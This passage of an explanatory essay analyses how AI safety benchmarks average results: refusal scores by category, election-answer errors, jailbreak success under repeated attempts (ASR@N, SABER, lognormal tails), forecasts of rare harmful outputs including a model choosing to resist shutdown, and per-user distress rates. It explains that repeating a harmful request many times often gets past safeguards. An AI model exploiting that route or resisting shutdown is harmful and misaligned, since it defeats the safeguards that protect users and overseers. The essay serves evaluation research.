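| Illegal activities | 84.6% | 52.0% | 100% |
| Sexually explicit content | 60.0% | 8.7% | 100% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 53.8% | 20.0% | 90.0% |
| Privacy and impersonation | 24.3% | 9.1% | 45.5% |

Weighting by prompt instead of by category changes the average only from 73.2% to 73.8%, because the ten categories are almost the same size. But a set with only the first two subjects in the table would average about 90%, and a set with only the last two would average about 39%. Claude Haiku 3.5 had the best overall score, 86.2%, but scored only 45.5% on privacy and impersonation. Command R had the worst overall score, 52.4%, but scored 90.9% on misinformation.

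Contreras's test statistics imply that the subject accounts for 64% of the variation in the 200 scores and the model for 15%. Contreras found no significant difference between any two models and attributed this to the small sample. The method probably contributed too, because it treated the large differences between subjects as noise, although every model had answered the same prompts. Comparing the models within each subject would cut the noise from 85% of the variation to 21%, and the overall difference between models would then be highly significant.

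The subject scores need some caution too, because Contreras works for the company that makes the test and ran it in May and June 2025 on models that are now out of date. The low score for privacy and impersonation also depends on a strict policy that counts imitating a public figure as a violation, though Contreras acknowledges that developers may regard it as satire.

A test of chatbots before the 2026 US midterm elections shows a similar spread between systems. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) gives results for seven systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI search features. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. Claude's rate was one in three, Copilot's was one in four and ChatGPT's was one in ten. If all seven systems gave the same number of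 answers, the other four must have averaged about 7%. The overall rate therefore doesn't describe the weakest or the strongest systems. It also doesn't estimate how often voters received a wrong answer, because some of these systems may have far more users than others.

Context may also have affected these results. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR that Anthropic objected to part of the test because the researchers had sent some questions through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit behind the test replied that it had found comparable results on the ordinary website.

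The language of the questions also changes the average. De la Fuente and colleagues asked six models the same questions in English and Spanish, and found that 29% of the English answers and 45% of the Spanish ones were inaccurate, outdated or incomplete. Since the test had equal numbers of answers in each language, the pooled rate was 37%. If one voter in ten asked in Spanish, the rate would be 30.6%. Neither figure is a national estimate, because the researchers chose ten states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or disputes over elections.

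The models also lost different amounts of accuracy in Spanish. GPT-5.5's share of accurate and complete answers fell from 89% in English to 82% in Spanish, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 64% to 40%, so the gap between them grew from 25 points to 42. De la Fuente and colleagues ran each question only once, so they advise readers to treat such differences as indicative rather than exact.

Refusals further complicate comparisons between languages. In the test that Gardner describes, 32% of Spanish voting questions led to a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A chatbot that declines to answer cannot state a false deadline, so if a tester divides the number of false answers by the number of questions asked, a system can improve its Spanish score by answering fewer Spanish questions.

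### Whether one fixed public test is enough

If models P and Q take the same public test, the mix of prompts doesn't affect which one ranks first, because P is better on both kinds of prompt. A developer might argue that the mix doesn't matter for choosing between any models that take the same public test, since it is the same for all of them and outsiders can check the result.

The reply fails when models have different weaknesses. Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked five open models harmful questions under several conditions. In one condition the model had no documents, and in another it received a Wikipedia article containing the dangerous answer. The next table gives the share of questions that two of the models answered correctly, so a higher share is worse.

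| | No documents | Article containing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% |

Qwen looks safer than Gemma when questions come without documents, but less safe when they come with them. If 30% of the questions in a test include a document, Gemma gives the dangerous answer to 40.5% of questions and Qwen to 36.0%. If 80% include one, Gemma gives it to 65.1% and Qwen to 69.5%. The order changes when the share is about 55%. A test with a fixed share would always rank the two models the same way, but the ranking would depend on whether its designers had chosen a share above or below 55%.

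Irrelevant documents had the opposite effect. When the models received random articles on safe subjects, Gemma's rate fell to 2.0% and Qwen's to 2.3%. Indira Saravanan and Fraser distinguish a model that refuses to give a dangerous answer from one that cannot find the answer in its documents. A test with many irrelevant documents could give a reassuring average because the model cannot find the dangerous answers.

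A shared test can also be unfair because of how its prompts were selected. Suppose that models A and B each have an average attack success probability of 10% per prompt, and that the probabilities vary as in the earlier beta distribution with *a* = 1 and *b* = 9. The prompts that work well on A are no more likely than others to work on B. A tester tries every prompt once on A and keeps those that succeed. When the tester tries these prompts again, A will fail 18% of the time and B only 10%, although the two models are equally safe on the original population of prompts. In the OpenAI test described earlier, attacker models had written jailbreaks specifically to get past earlier GPT models, so a newer model's lower rate on those prompts may partly reflect how they were selected.

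Publishing the prompts also lets developers train their models on them. Contreras withheld most of the prompts for this reason. An uneven set also rewards work on its largest category. In the example with explosives, halving the failure rate on that subject alone would improve the score by 7.7 points on the full set and by 1.4 on the balanced one. But secret prompts are harder for outsiders to check. Chouldechova and colleagues could discover that some "harmful" political prompts broke no policy only because the earlier researchers had published the prompts. Test designers can keep some prompts private and let independent reviewers inspect them, which reduces both problems without removing either.

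Even a perfect set of prompts cannot make up for a judge that treats models differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak for which a judge that followed fixed rules reported success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT reported 64% and 36%, which reverses the order. Reweighting the prompts cannot determine which model was safer; for that, people would have to read a sample of each model's answers and find out where each judge went wrong.

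## Why repeated attempts depend on more than the average

An attacker can send the same harmful request to a model a thousand times and keep the one answer that helps. The relevant measure is then ASR@N, the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. Two sets of prompts can have the same success rate on a single attempt but very different values of ASR@N. This problem has no counterpart in the debate over impact factors, because an article collects its citations only once.

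### From one attempt to many

Suppose a prompt works with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All *N* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. ASR@N is the mean of this quantity over the prompts:

$$\text{ASR@}N = \mathrm{E}\left[1-(1-p)^N\right] = 1-\int_0^1 (1-p)^N f(p)\,dp$$

*f* is again the distribution of success probabilities. With one attempt, the formula gives the ordinary mean. With more attempts, each extra point of *p* adds less than the one before. Over ten attempts, a prompt with *p* = 10% has a 65% chance of working at least once, and doubling *p* to 20% raises that only to 89%. Two prompts at 0% and 20% therefore have an average chance of 45%, while two prompts at 10% have an average chance of 65%. Jensen's inequality states the general rule that when a curve bends downward, unequal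 inputs give a lower average result than equal inputs with the same mean.

For two attempts, the loss from inequality is exactly the variance between prompts:

$$\text{ASR@}2 = 2\mu-\mu^2-\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

For larger *N*, higher powers of *p* matter too, so ASR@N depends on finer details of the distribution. The loss is greatest when every prompt either always works or never does, because further attempts then gain nothing. For any set of prompts with mean μ,

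$$\mu \;\le\; \text{ASR@}N \;\le\; 1-(1-\mu)^N$$

With a mean of 1.44% and 100 attempts, this range runs from 1.44% to 76.6%. The three sets of 1,000 prompts from the first section are spread across it.

| Attempts per prompt | All prompts at 1.44% | Three groups, at 0.1%, 5% and 90% | 16 prompts at 90%, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44% | 1.44% | 1.44% |
| 10 | 13.5% | 5.5% | 1.6% |
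| 100 | 76.6% | 18.5% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 66.9% | 1.6% |

In each set, 100 attempts per prompt produce 1,440 successes on average. In the three-group set, 900 of those successes come from the ten most dangerous prompts, so they add only ten to the number of prompts reached. The attacker also reaches about 89 of the 90 prompts with a 5% success rate and 86 of the 900 with a 0.1% rate, for a total of 185 prompts. A developer who assumed that all prompts shared the mean rate would expect about four times as many.

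The formula applies to repeated attempts at the same goals. If each attempt uses a newly drawn prompt, the mean alone determines the chance of at least one success. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, so an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than it predicts.

### The tail near zero

Beta distributions show how much two sets with the same mean can differ. The next table compares the earlier distribution (*a* = 1, *b* = 9) with a more unequal one (*a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.9). Both have a mean success probability of 10%.

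| Attempts per prompt | *a* = 1, *b* = 9 | *a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 53% | 26% |
| 100 | 92% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 53% |

The first family reaches 90% after 81 attempts per prompt, while the second would need about five billion. In the second family, 49% of prompts have a success probability below one in 1,000, compared with fewer than 1% in the first. A quarter of the prompts in the second family have a success probability below one in a million.

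Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used the same reasoning to explain a puzzle in real data. John Hughes and colleagues had attacked several models repeatedly with 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. For most models, the shortfall from complete success across the requests fell as a power law, roughly in proportion to *N*⁻ᵇ, where *b* is a constant (not the second number of the beta distribution). But for any single request, the chance that every attempt fails is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which falls exponentially, and therefore much faster. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this exponential fall for individual requests and found the same contrast when small language models repeatedly attempted 128 mathematics problems.

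The two patterns are compatible because some prompts take more attempts to work than others. After *N* attempts, almost all prompts with a success probability well above 1/*N* have worked at least once, and almost all of those well below it have not. The share that has not yet worked is therefore roughly the share with a success probability below 1/*N*. If that share shrinks as a power of 1/*N*, the total follows a power law, even though no single prompt does.

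Schaeffer and colleagues proved the precise version of this. If the density of success probabilities near zero is approximately *C* times *p* to the power *b* − 1, then for large *N*

$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N) \approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b}$$

When most prompts have already worked, the left-hand side almost equals the share that have not. In the family with *a* = 1 and *b* = 9, the density near zero is 9, so *C* is 9 and the exponent is 1. The formula then gives 9/*N*, close to the exact share of 9/(9 + *N*). The converse of the theorem also holds under mild conditions, so a true power law in ASR@N requires this shape near zero.

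Llama 3 8B was the exception. Its ASR@N rose faster than any power law because every prompt worked within the allowed number of attempts, which left no tail of nearly impossible prompts.

Schaeffer and colleagues call these distributions heavy-tailed. The tail that matters here consists of prompts with success probabilities near zero, which add almost nothing to the mean. Their closest counterparts in a journal are the articles that hardly anyone cites, whereas the heavy tail in citation data consists of the few papers that receive much of the total. In the three-group set, the 900 safest prompts account for 6% of the expected successes on one attempt, but 85% of the prompts that succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

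The citation problem returns if a tester reports the average number of attempts needed for a first success. In the family with *a* = 1 and *b* = 9, a randomly chosen prompt has an even chance of working within nine attempts, but the mean number of attempts is infinite. The chance of needing more than *N* attempts falls only as 1/*N*, which corresponds to an exponent of 2 in Newman's terms. At that exponent, the sample mean does not converge as more prompts are sampled. Real testers stop after some maximum number of attempts, so any average they report depends on that maximum.

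### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Running 1,000 attempts on every prompt is expensive, so testers would like to predict the result from fewer. Putting each prompt's measured success rate into 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ can give far too low a prediction, because this treats a prompt with no successes so far as one that can never succeed. In the family with *a* = 1 and *b* = 9, 64.3% of prompts would show no success in five attempts, so this method could never predict more than 35.7% for any number of attempts, while the true figure at 100 attempts is 92%.

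Feng and colleagues avoid this by fitting a beta-binomial distribution to the counts of successes, which allows for prompts that could work but have not yet done so. They call their method SABER. For large *N*, the beta distribution implies

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,N^{-a}$$

The number *a* therefore determines how fast the unbroken share shrinks. With *a* = 1, ten times as many attempts leave a tenth of that share unbroken, while with *a* = 0.1 they leave 79% of it. The formula given by Feng and colleagues implies that risk grows slowly when *a* is small, although they write at one point that it grows quickly.

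Their preferred version starts from the measured result at *n* attempts and uses the fit only to extend it:

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}$$

They tested this version on the 159 HarmBench requests, using 12 combinations of three attack methods, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, it predicted ASR@1000 with a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. In one combination, where the true rate was 92.6%, SABER predicted 89.4% and the obvious method predicted 77.2%. In another, ten attempts per request were enough for SABER to predict the rate at 50 attempts to within 0.25 points, while the obvious method was off by 22.7 points.

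These are good predictions over a tenfold extension, but SABER predicted too low a rate in nine of the 12 combinations and too high a rate in only two. The largest error was also an underestimate, 82.5% against a true rate of 88.6%. This pattern would appear if the unbroken share shrinks faster at high *N* than it can under a beta distribution.

Extending the curve much further is riskier. A beta distribution gives no prompt a success probability of exactly zero, so it implies that every prompt eventually works. But some requests may be impossible in practice, for example because a filter always blocks the answer. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of prompts can never work and ASR@N levels off at 1 − π. However, a prompt that has failed 100 times could have a success probability of zero, one in a million or one in 1,000. The data can hardly distinguish these, though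 they would give very different results at a million attempts per prompt.

### Power law or lognormal

Biroli rejected the power law in *Escaping Alignment* (September 2026). He argued that success probabilities follow a lognormal distribution across prompts, so their logarithms follow a bell curve. As *p* approaches zero, a lognormal density shrinks faster than any power of *p*. If so, prompts that withstand very many attempts are rarer than the beta distribution predicts, and the exponent in the power law should keep rising as the attempts continue.

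In Biroli's measurements, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at a few hundred, with no sign of levelling off. At an exponent of 2, making ten times as many attempts cuts the unbroken share to 1% of its previous value.

He then compared his model with the beta distribution on two Qwen language models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. He fitted both to tests with up to 100 variations of each prompt and used them to predict the results for up to 10,000. The error in the predicted unbroken share, on a base-10 logarithmic scale, was 0.09 for his model on both language models, and 0.22 and 0.29 for the beta distribution. His predictions were therefore typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the beta distribution.

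The practical gain was small for the 3-billion-parameter model. The two predictions were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts and diverged only when the share of prompts still unbroken was below one in 1,000, which is less than half a prompt in a test of 400. The result is more useful for the larger model, where the predictions diverged within a few hundred attempts.

False alarms by the judge could also make the exponent rise. If a judge occasionally flags harmless answers, even a prompt that never works will eventually seem to, and the tail near zero disappears from the data. In a blind human check of answers from the smaller Qwen model, only 14% of those flagged by the main judge were harmful. Biroli repeated the analysis with a stricter judge, whose flags were right 79% of the time. The exponent still rose, and the lognormal model kept its advantage in predicting new results. False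 alarms are therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, although they still affect the absolute rates.

Biroli also explains why some data sets seem to switch from a power law to an exponential curve at high *N*. A finite set always contains one hardest prompt. Once the others have worked, only that prompt's curve remains, and it is exponential whatever distribution the prompts came from. The switch therefore happens at higher *N* in larger sets and does not show that the model behaves differently after many attempts. The same explanation may apply to Llama 3 8B, since all 159 of its prompts had worked.

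Citation analysts have had nearly the same dispute about the tails that Brzezinski tested. In both disputes, the lognormal and power-law curves are similar through most of the data and differ mainly in a tail with few observations. A lognormal distribution is reassuring for citations, because averages then stabilize, but worrying for repeated attacks, because a developer who trusts the power law will overestimate how many prompts remain unbroken.

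The beta distribution is adequate for a tenfold extension like SABER's, and Biroli's evidence favours the lognormal for longer ones. But he tested only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and mostly used an attack that requires access to a model's internals, so the same curve may not hold for a large commercial model.

### Rankings that change with the number of attempts

The ranking of two attack methods can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Suppose one method has a 2% chance of success on every prompt, while the other's chance varies across prompts according to the family with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.9. The second method's mean is five times as high, but the first overtakes it at the 18th attempt because the second almost never succeeds on some prompts.

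Feng and colleagues found such a reversal in tests on GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. On a single attempt, a method called ADV-LLM had a higher success rate than one called text augmentation. By 15 attempts, text augmentation was ahead, and by 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

A model's settings can have a similar effect. In the temperature experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, described earlier, the one-attempt success rate stayed near 20% at most settings, but the share of prompts that worked at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature. With a mean of 20%, that share can be as low as 20%, if a fifth of the prompts always work and the rest never do, or almost 100%, if every prompt is equally likely to work. At higher temperatures, prompts that had almost never worked gained a small chance of working, which raises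 the mean only slightly but makes a success in 49 attempts much more likely.

That experiment also casts doubt on an earlier comparison, in which one jailbreak scored 89% and a rival scored 31%. The first method had 392 answers to choose from for each request, while the second had one. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a prompt with a 1% chance of success per answer has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 answers. The scores therefore do not show which method is better per attempt.

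Simply repeating a request may work as well as sophisticated jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to a Llama 2 model without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature, and at least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreaks on the same model, the best scored 88% with about 50 attempts, and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Many of the 160 requests are harmless, as described earlier, so 83% is a poor guide to the danger. The result still suggests that a new jailbreak needs to beat simple repetition with the same number of attempts.

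In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models in October 2026. On one model, Vicuna, the DeepInception attack succeeded on 32% of 50 requests with one answer per request. The rewriting attack succeeded on 64%, but it could use up to 25 answers per request. When the researchers allowed both attacks at most five answers, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. The change also reduced the number of separate searches rewriting could run, so the number of answers does not explain the whole reversal.

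They also sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 unchanged, at a standard temperature. None succeeded when tried once, but when each was tried 100 times, 50%, 80% or 100% succeeded at least once, depending on the judge. The 100% came from a program that counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, even an incoherent one. In an informal manual check, the share was about 42%.

A model can show a 0% success rate on one attempt per request and 50% within 100 attempts. If each of the 50 requests had a 0.69% chance of working per attempt, about half would work within 100 attempts, but a single pass through all 50 would produce no successes 71% of the time. A tester who saw this could easily conclude that the model was safe against plain requests.

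Repeated attempts also magnify a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a model that never gives a harmful one will have a measured rate of 1% on one attempt and, if the errors are independent, 63% over 100 attempts. A judge accurate enough for single answers may therefore be useless for ASR@100 unless someone checks the answers it flags. This makes the 50% that Nguyen and colleagues found with their most demanding judge less certain, although the manual check suggests most of it is real. They studied only three small models and ran the full experiment once.

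### Consistency in ordinary tasks

The same arithmetic applies to ordinary mistakes, with a wrong answer taking the place of a successful attack. A user who relies on a model for the same kind of task every day needs it to be right every time. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *q*, it answers correctly on all *N* attempts with probability *q*ᴺ. If *q* is 97%, the model has an 89% chance of answering correctly four times in a row and a 61% chance of doing so 16 times in a row.

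*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of consistency with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. It arranged the questions in groups of four close variants and tested 18 models. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On a stricter measure, which required a model to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, those five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Among 12 representative models, the lowest score on the stricter measure was 18.6%.

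Differences in difficulty between questions raise this score, for the same reason that differences between prompts lower ASR@N. At a given overall error rate, a model whose errors fall on a few questions gets more of the others right every time. Four runs of four variants make 16 answers per group. With independent errors, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 right in 61% of groups. The best models scored 85.8%, which suggests that their errors were concentrated in some groups. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the test, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than on text.

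Kelly and colleagues built each group around a question that at least one of five earlier models had answered wrongly at least once in four tries. The test therefore contains more hard cases than a random sample of easy questions would, and these percentages do not estimate how often the models make mistakes in everyday use. The gap between the two measures is more informative, because a user who had seen only the 96% to 98% would probably not expect the best models to fail somewhere in about one group in seven.

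## What an average says about harm across a whole deployment

The mean is often the right figure for a developer who wants to know how much harm a model will do across all its users' conversations, however skewed the distribution is. Differences between prompts matter a great deal to an attacker who repeats the same requests, but much less to this developer.

### Expected failures and fresh queries

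The mean times the number of cases gives the total, so if a deployed model answers *n* queries with a mean failure probability of μ, the expected number of failures is *n*μ, even if the failures are correlated.

The mean determines even more if every query is a fresh, independent draw from the same population. Nobody knows in advance whether the next query will be a safe or a dangerous one, so its chance of failing is μ. The chance that *n* such queries all pass is (1 − μ)ⁿ, which gives

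$$\Pr(\text{at least one failure}) = 1-(1-\mu)^n$$

This is exact, and the full distribution of the number of failures also depends only on *n* and μ. In the previous section, 100 attempts at every prompt produced at least one failure on between 1.6% and 76.6% of the prompts, depending on which of the three sets of 1,000 was used. But the chance of at least one failure in 100 freshly drawn queries is 76.6% for all three sets.

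In an appendix, Feng and colleagues apply this result to a service that receives a stream of messages, only some of which are attacks. Their formula uses the mean success probability of an attack as μ, which is right only if every message is an attack. Otherwise μ is that probability multiplied by the share of messages that are attacks. Suppose one message in 1,000 is an attack, and attacks succeed 10% of the time on average. Then μ is 0.01%, and 10,000 messages have a 63% chance of including at least one successful attack.

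They also consider an attacker who aims every attempt at a single request. If that request's success rate is drawn from the earlier beta distribution with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.9, the chance of at least one success in the same 10,000 messages falls to 26%. The expected number of successes is one in both cases, but in the second case most requests yield none and a few yield several.

### Severity, repetition and catastrophe

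Counting failures is enough only if they are about equally bad. If *h* is the harm that a failure on a given query would do, the expected harm per query is

$$\mathrm{E}(p\,h) = \mathrm{E}(p)\,\mathrm{E}(h) + \mathrm{Cov}(p,h)$$

The last term, the covariance, is negative when a model fails less often on more dangerous queries, as developers intend. Suppose 99% of queries are ordinary, and the model fails on 2% of them, doing one unit of harm each time. The other 1% are dangerous, and the model fails on 0.1% of them, doing 1,000 units of harm each time. The dangerous queries then account for about one in 2,000 failures but about a third of the expected harm. If an update doubled the failure rate on dangerous queries, the overall failure rate would rise from 1.981% to 1.982%, while the expected harm would rise by about a third.

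Mean harm per query would have shown the change, so a defender of the mean can fairly reply that the developer averaged the wrong quantity. But calculating that mean requires expressing very different harms in one unit, and if losses are heavy-tailed, a reliable estimate would take many queries.

Adding up failures also assumes that the tenth failure harms a person no more than the first. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, argues that some harms compound, because people who act on a distorted belief end up in situations that the belief has shaped. If the harm to a person grew with the square of the number of failures, the total harm to 10,000 people with 100 failures each would be 100 times the total harm to a million people with one failure each, even though the failure rate would be the same.

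The mean is least useful when a single event could cause harm too grave to offset. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, call a setting low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. In such a setting, only the average behaviour matters, taken over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system.

A formal version of the idea uses the most that one decision can cost, ρ, and the number of decisions a system makes before retraining catches up, *k*. Over *T* decisions, the aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always acts as intended, to the order of

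$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

The average loss per decision is then on the order of ρ*k*/√*T*, which shrinks as the system keeps running. With ρ at $10 and *k* at 1,000, it is about $1 after 100 million decisions and 10 cents after 10 billion. This is not reassuring if ρ*k*, the damage possible before anyone can retrain the system, is large compared with everything at stake.

Suppose one company expects 10,000 failures a year at $100 each, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $1 billion failure. Both have an expected loss of $1 million a year. The first can treat its losses as a running cost, while the second will probably lose nothing for decades but may not survive a failure if it happens.

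For fresh queries, the mean still determines the chance of such an event. To keep that chance below 1% over a billion queries, μ must be below about one in 100 billion. By the rule of three, testing this directly would take about 300 billion queries without a failure.

A system can be unsafe overall even if the stakes of each decision are low. If people cannot judge whether its decisions are good, retraining will not correct the bad ones, and many small errors can add up to a serious one without any single large failure.

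### A test without the dangerous queries

The true mean failure rate can be what a developer needs, but the mean from a test can be far from it. Suppose one query in 10,000 makes a model fail half the time and the rest never do. The true mean is 0.005%, so a million queries would produce about 50 failures. A test of 1,000 queries drawn from the same population has a 90% chance of including none that can cause a failure, since 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ is 0.905. In that case the measured failure rate is zero, even if the tester runs every query a thousand times.

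With one attempt per query, the measured rate is zero in 95% of tests, because a dangerous query in the test may still pass. In the other 5%, the measured rate is at least 0.1%, or 20 times the true rate. These errors average out across tests, so the test is statistically unbiased, but no single test of this size can produce a figure close to 0.005%. After a result of zero, the rule of three would give a correct upper limit of 0.3%, but that is 60 times the true rate.

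### Forecasts from the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from tests in which they had not yet occurred. Their method starts with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the failure. If these probabilities rise steadily from the ordinary queries to the worst ones in the test, extending the trend may indicate how high the probability will be for the worst query in a much larger set.

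They convert each probability into a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with *p* but has no upper or lower limit, so extending a line through the scores can never produce a probability above 1. They rank the queries in the test and take the ten with the highest scores. For each of these, they compare the score with the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and they fit a straight line by least squares. If *pₙ* is the success probability that one query in *n* reaches or exceeds, the line implies

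$$-\log p_n = K\,n^{-c}$$

where *K* and *c* are constants taken from the fit. The next table illustrates the extrapolation with invented figures, using two points instead of ten.

| Share of queries at least this dangerous | Success probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test of 1,000 queries |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test of 1,000 queries |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
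| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

The justification comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, those values tend towards one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, whose tail becomes a straight line on this plot. They support this assumption by analogy with the way language models improve with more training, so it is plausible but unproven.

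Unlike ASR@*N* after many attempts, a forecast for a deployment depends on the few queries that work most often.

#### Accuracy

In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues then measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models were to give one specific harmful answer to each query. The researchers could read these probabilities directly from a model's internal calculations, without sampling thousands of answers.

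The researchers tested small groups of queries and used the results to forecast the highest success probability of any query in much larger groups. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value. If the worst query succeeded once in 1,000 attempts, such a forecast would lie between one in 10,000 and one in 100. Across all the sizes they tried, including tests of only 100 queries, the share was 72%.

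Some of the other 14% of forecasts must have been far off. On nearly the same task, forecasting from 1,000 queries to 90,000, the average error was 1.2 orders of magnitude. If 86% of those errors were also below one order of magnitude, the rest must have averaged at least 2.4 orders, or a factor of about 250.

Jones and colleagues compared their method with a lognormal fit to all the queries in a test. That fit treats −log *p* as lognormal, whereas Biroli's model treats *p* itself as lognormal. Their method underestimated the highest success probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the lognormal fit. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so theirs tends to overestimate the risk. That is the safer error for a developer deciding whether to release a model, although it could delay the release of a model that is safe enough.

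The difference was larger when they forecast how many queries would exceed a fixed success probability that no test query had reached. With 1,000 test queries, their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 6, and the lognormal forecasts by a factor of about 11,000. More test queries made the lognormal forecasts worse, probably because most of them come from the middle of the distribution and carry little information about the tail.

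They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when a model answers each of *n* queries once, where *pᵢ* is the success probability of query *i*:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Averaged over fresh draws of n queries, the chance of at least one harmful output is 1 − (1 − μ)ⁿ, where μ is the mean chance per query. The forecast therefore supplements the mean by helping to estimate the part that comes from queries too rare to appear in the test. When extrapolating from 1,000 queries to as many as 500,000, the forecast was typically off by a factor of about 20, compared with more than 300 for the lognormal fit. The chance of at least one harmful output can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. For example, if each of 500,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the chance that at least one does is 99%.

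A model can give the same dangerous information in many ways, so one specific sentence is a narrow target. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. Forecasts of the highest success probability were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with about 3 when the highest value in the test was used as the forecast. A keyword is a crude measure, however, because an answer can contain it without being useful.

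They got similar results for harmful behaviour by the model itself. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a job, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as resisting a shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the lognormal fit. They caution that a model's choices on such questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended tasks.

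#### Limits

The forecasts depend on ten queries, so a different test from the same population can give a noticeably different line. A small test may also not reach the region where the line is straight. Jones and colleagues recommend adding uncertainty estimates, which their forecasts lacked.

To estimate harm across a deployment from a test average, one must assume that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same population. This assumption fails when attackers adapt to the model's refusals or users find new purposes for the model. Data from a trial release can help, but the population of queries may change again afterwards.

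The experiments covered at most three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. That is optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, and longer forecasts produced larger overestimates in another of their experiments.

The method also works only if the worst queries lie at the end of a continuous range. In the earlier example, one query in 10,000 fails half the time and the others never do, so nine tests in ten contain nothing from which to draw a line. If the other queries had small probabilities of failing, the method would produce a line, but the line would describe only those queries. A phrase that suddenly switches a model's behaviour could create such a separate group, and a tester would have to search for that phrase directly.

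### Users in distress

Records of real use avoid the problem of an unrepresentative test, but an analyst must still choose what to count, such as users or messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates for both. The technology site Gizmodo converted some of these rates into numbers of people and messages, using OpenAI's figure of about 18 billion messages a week. The next table completes the calculation for 800 million weekly users.

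| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week | Messages per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 1.8 million |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 9 million |
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 5.4 million |

The per-message rate makes the problem look much rarer than the per-user rate does because users send about 22 messages a week on average, and most of a distressed person's messages may show no sign of distress. For psychosis and mania, dividing flagged messages by flagged users gives about three messages per user, though rounding in the published rates alone means the true number could be from about 1.5 to 5. The same division would mislead for suicide because the user count covers only explicit signs of planning or intent,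 while the message count also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

Even an exact average would not show how the messages are distributed. Each of the 560,000 people might send about three, or 550,000 might send one each and the other 10,000 might send 125 each. Those 10,000 would need a different kind of help, but no one could tell from either published rate that they existed.

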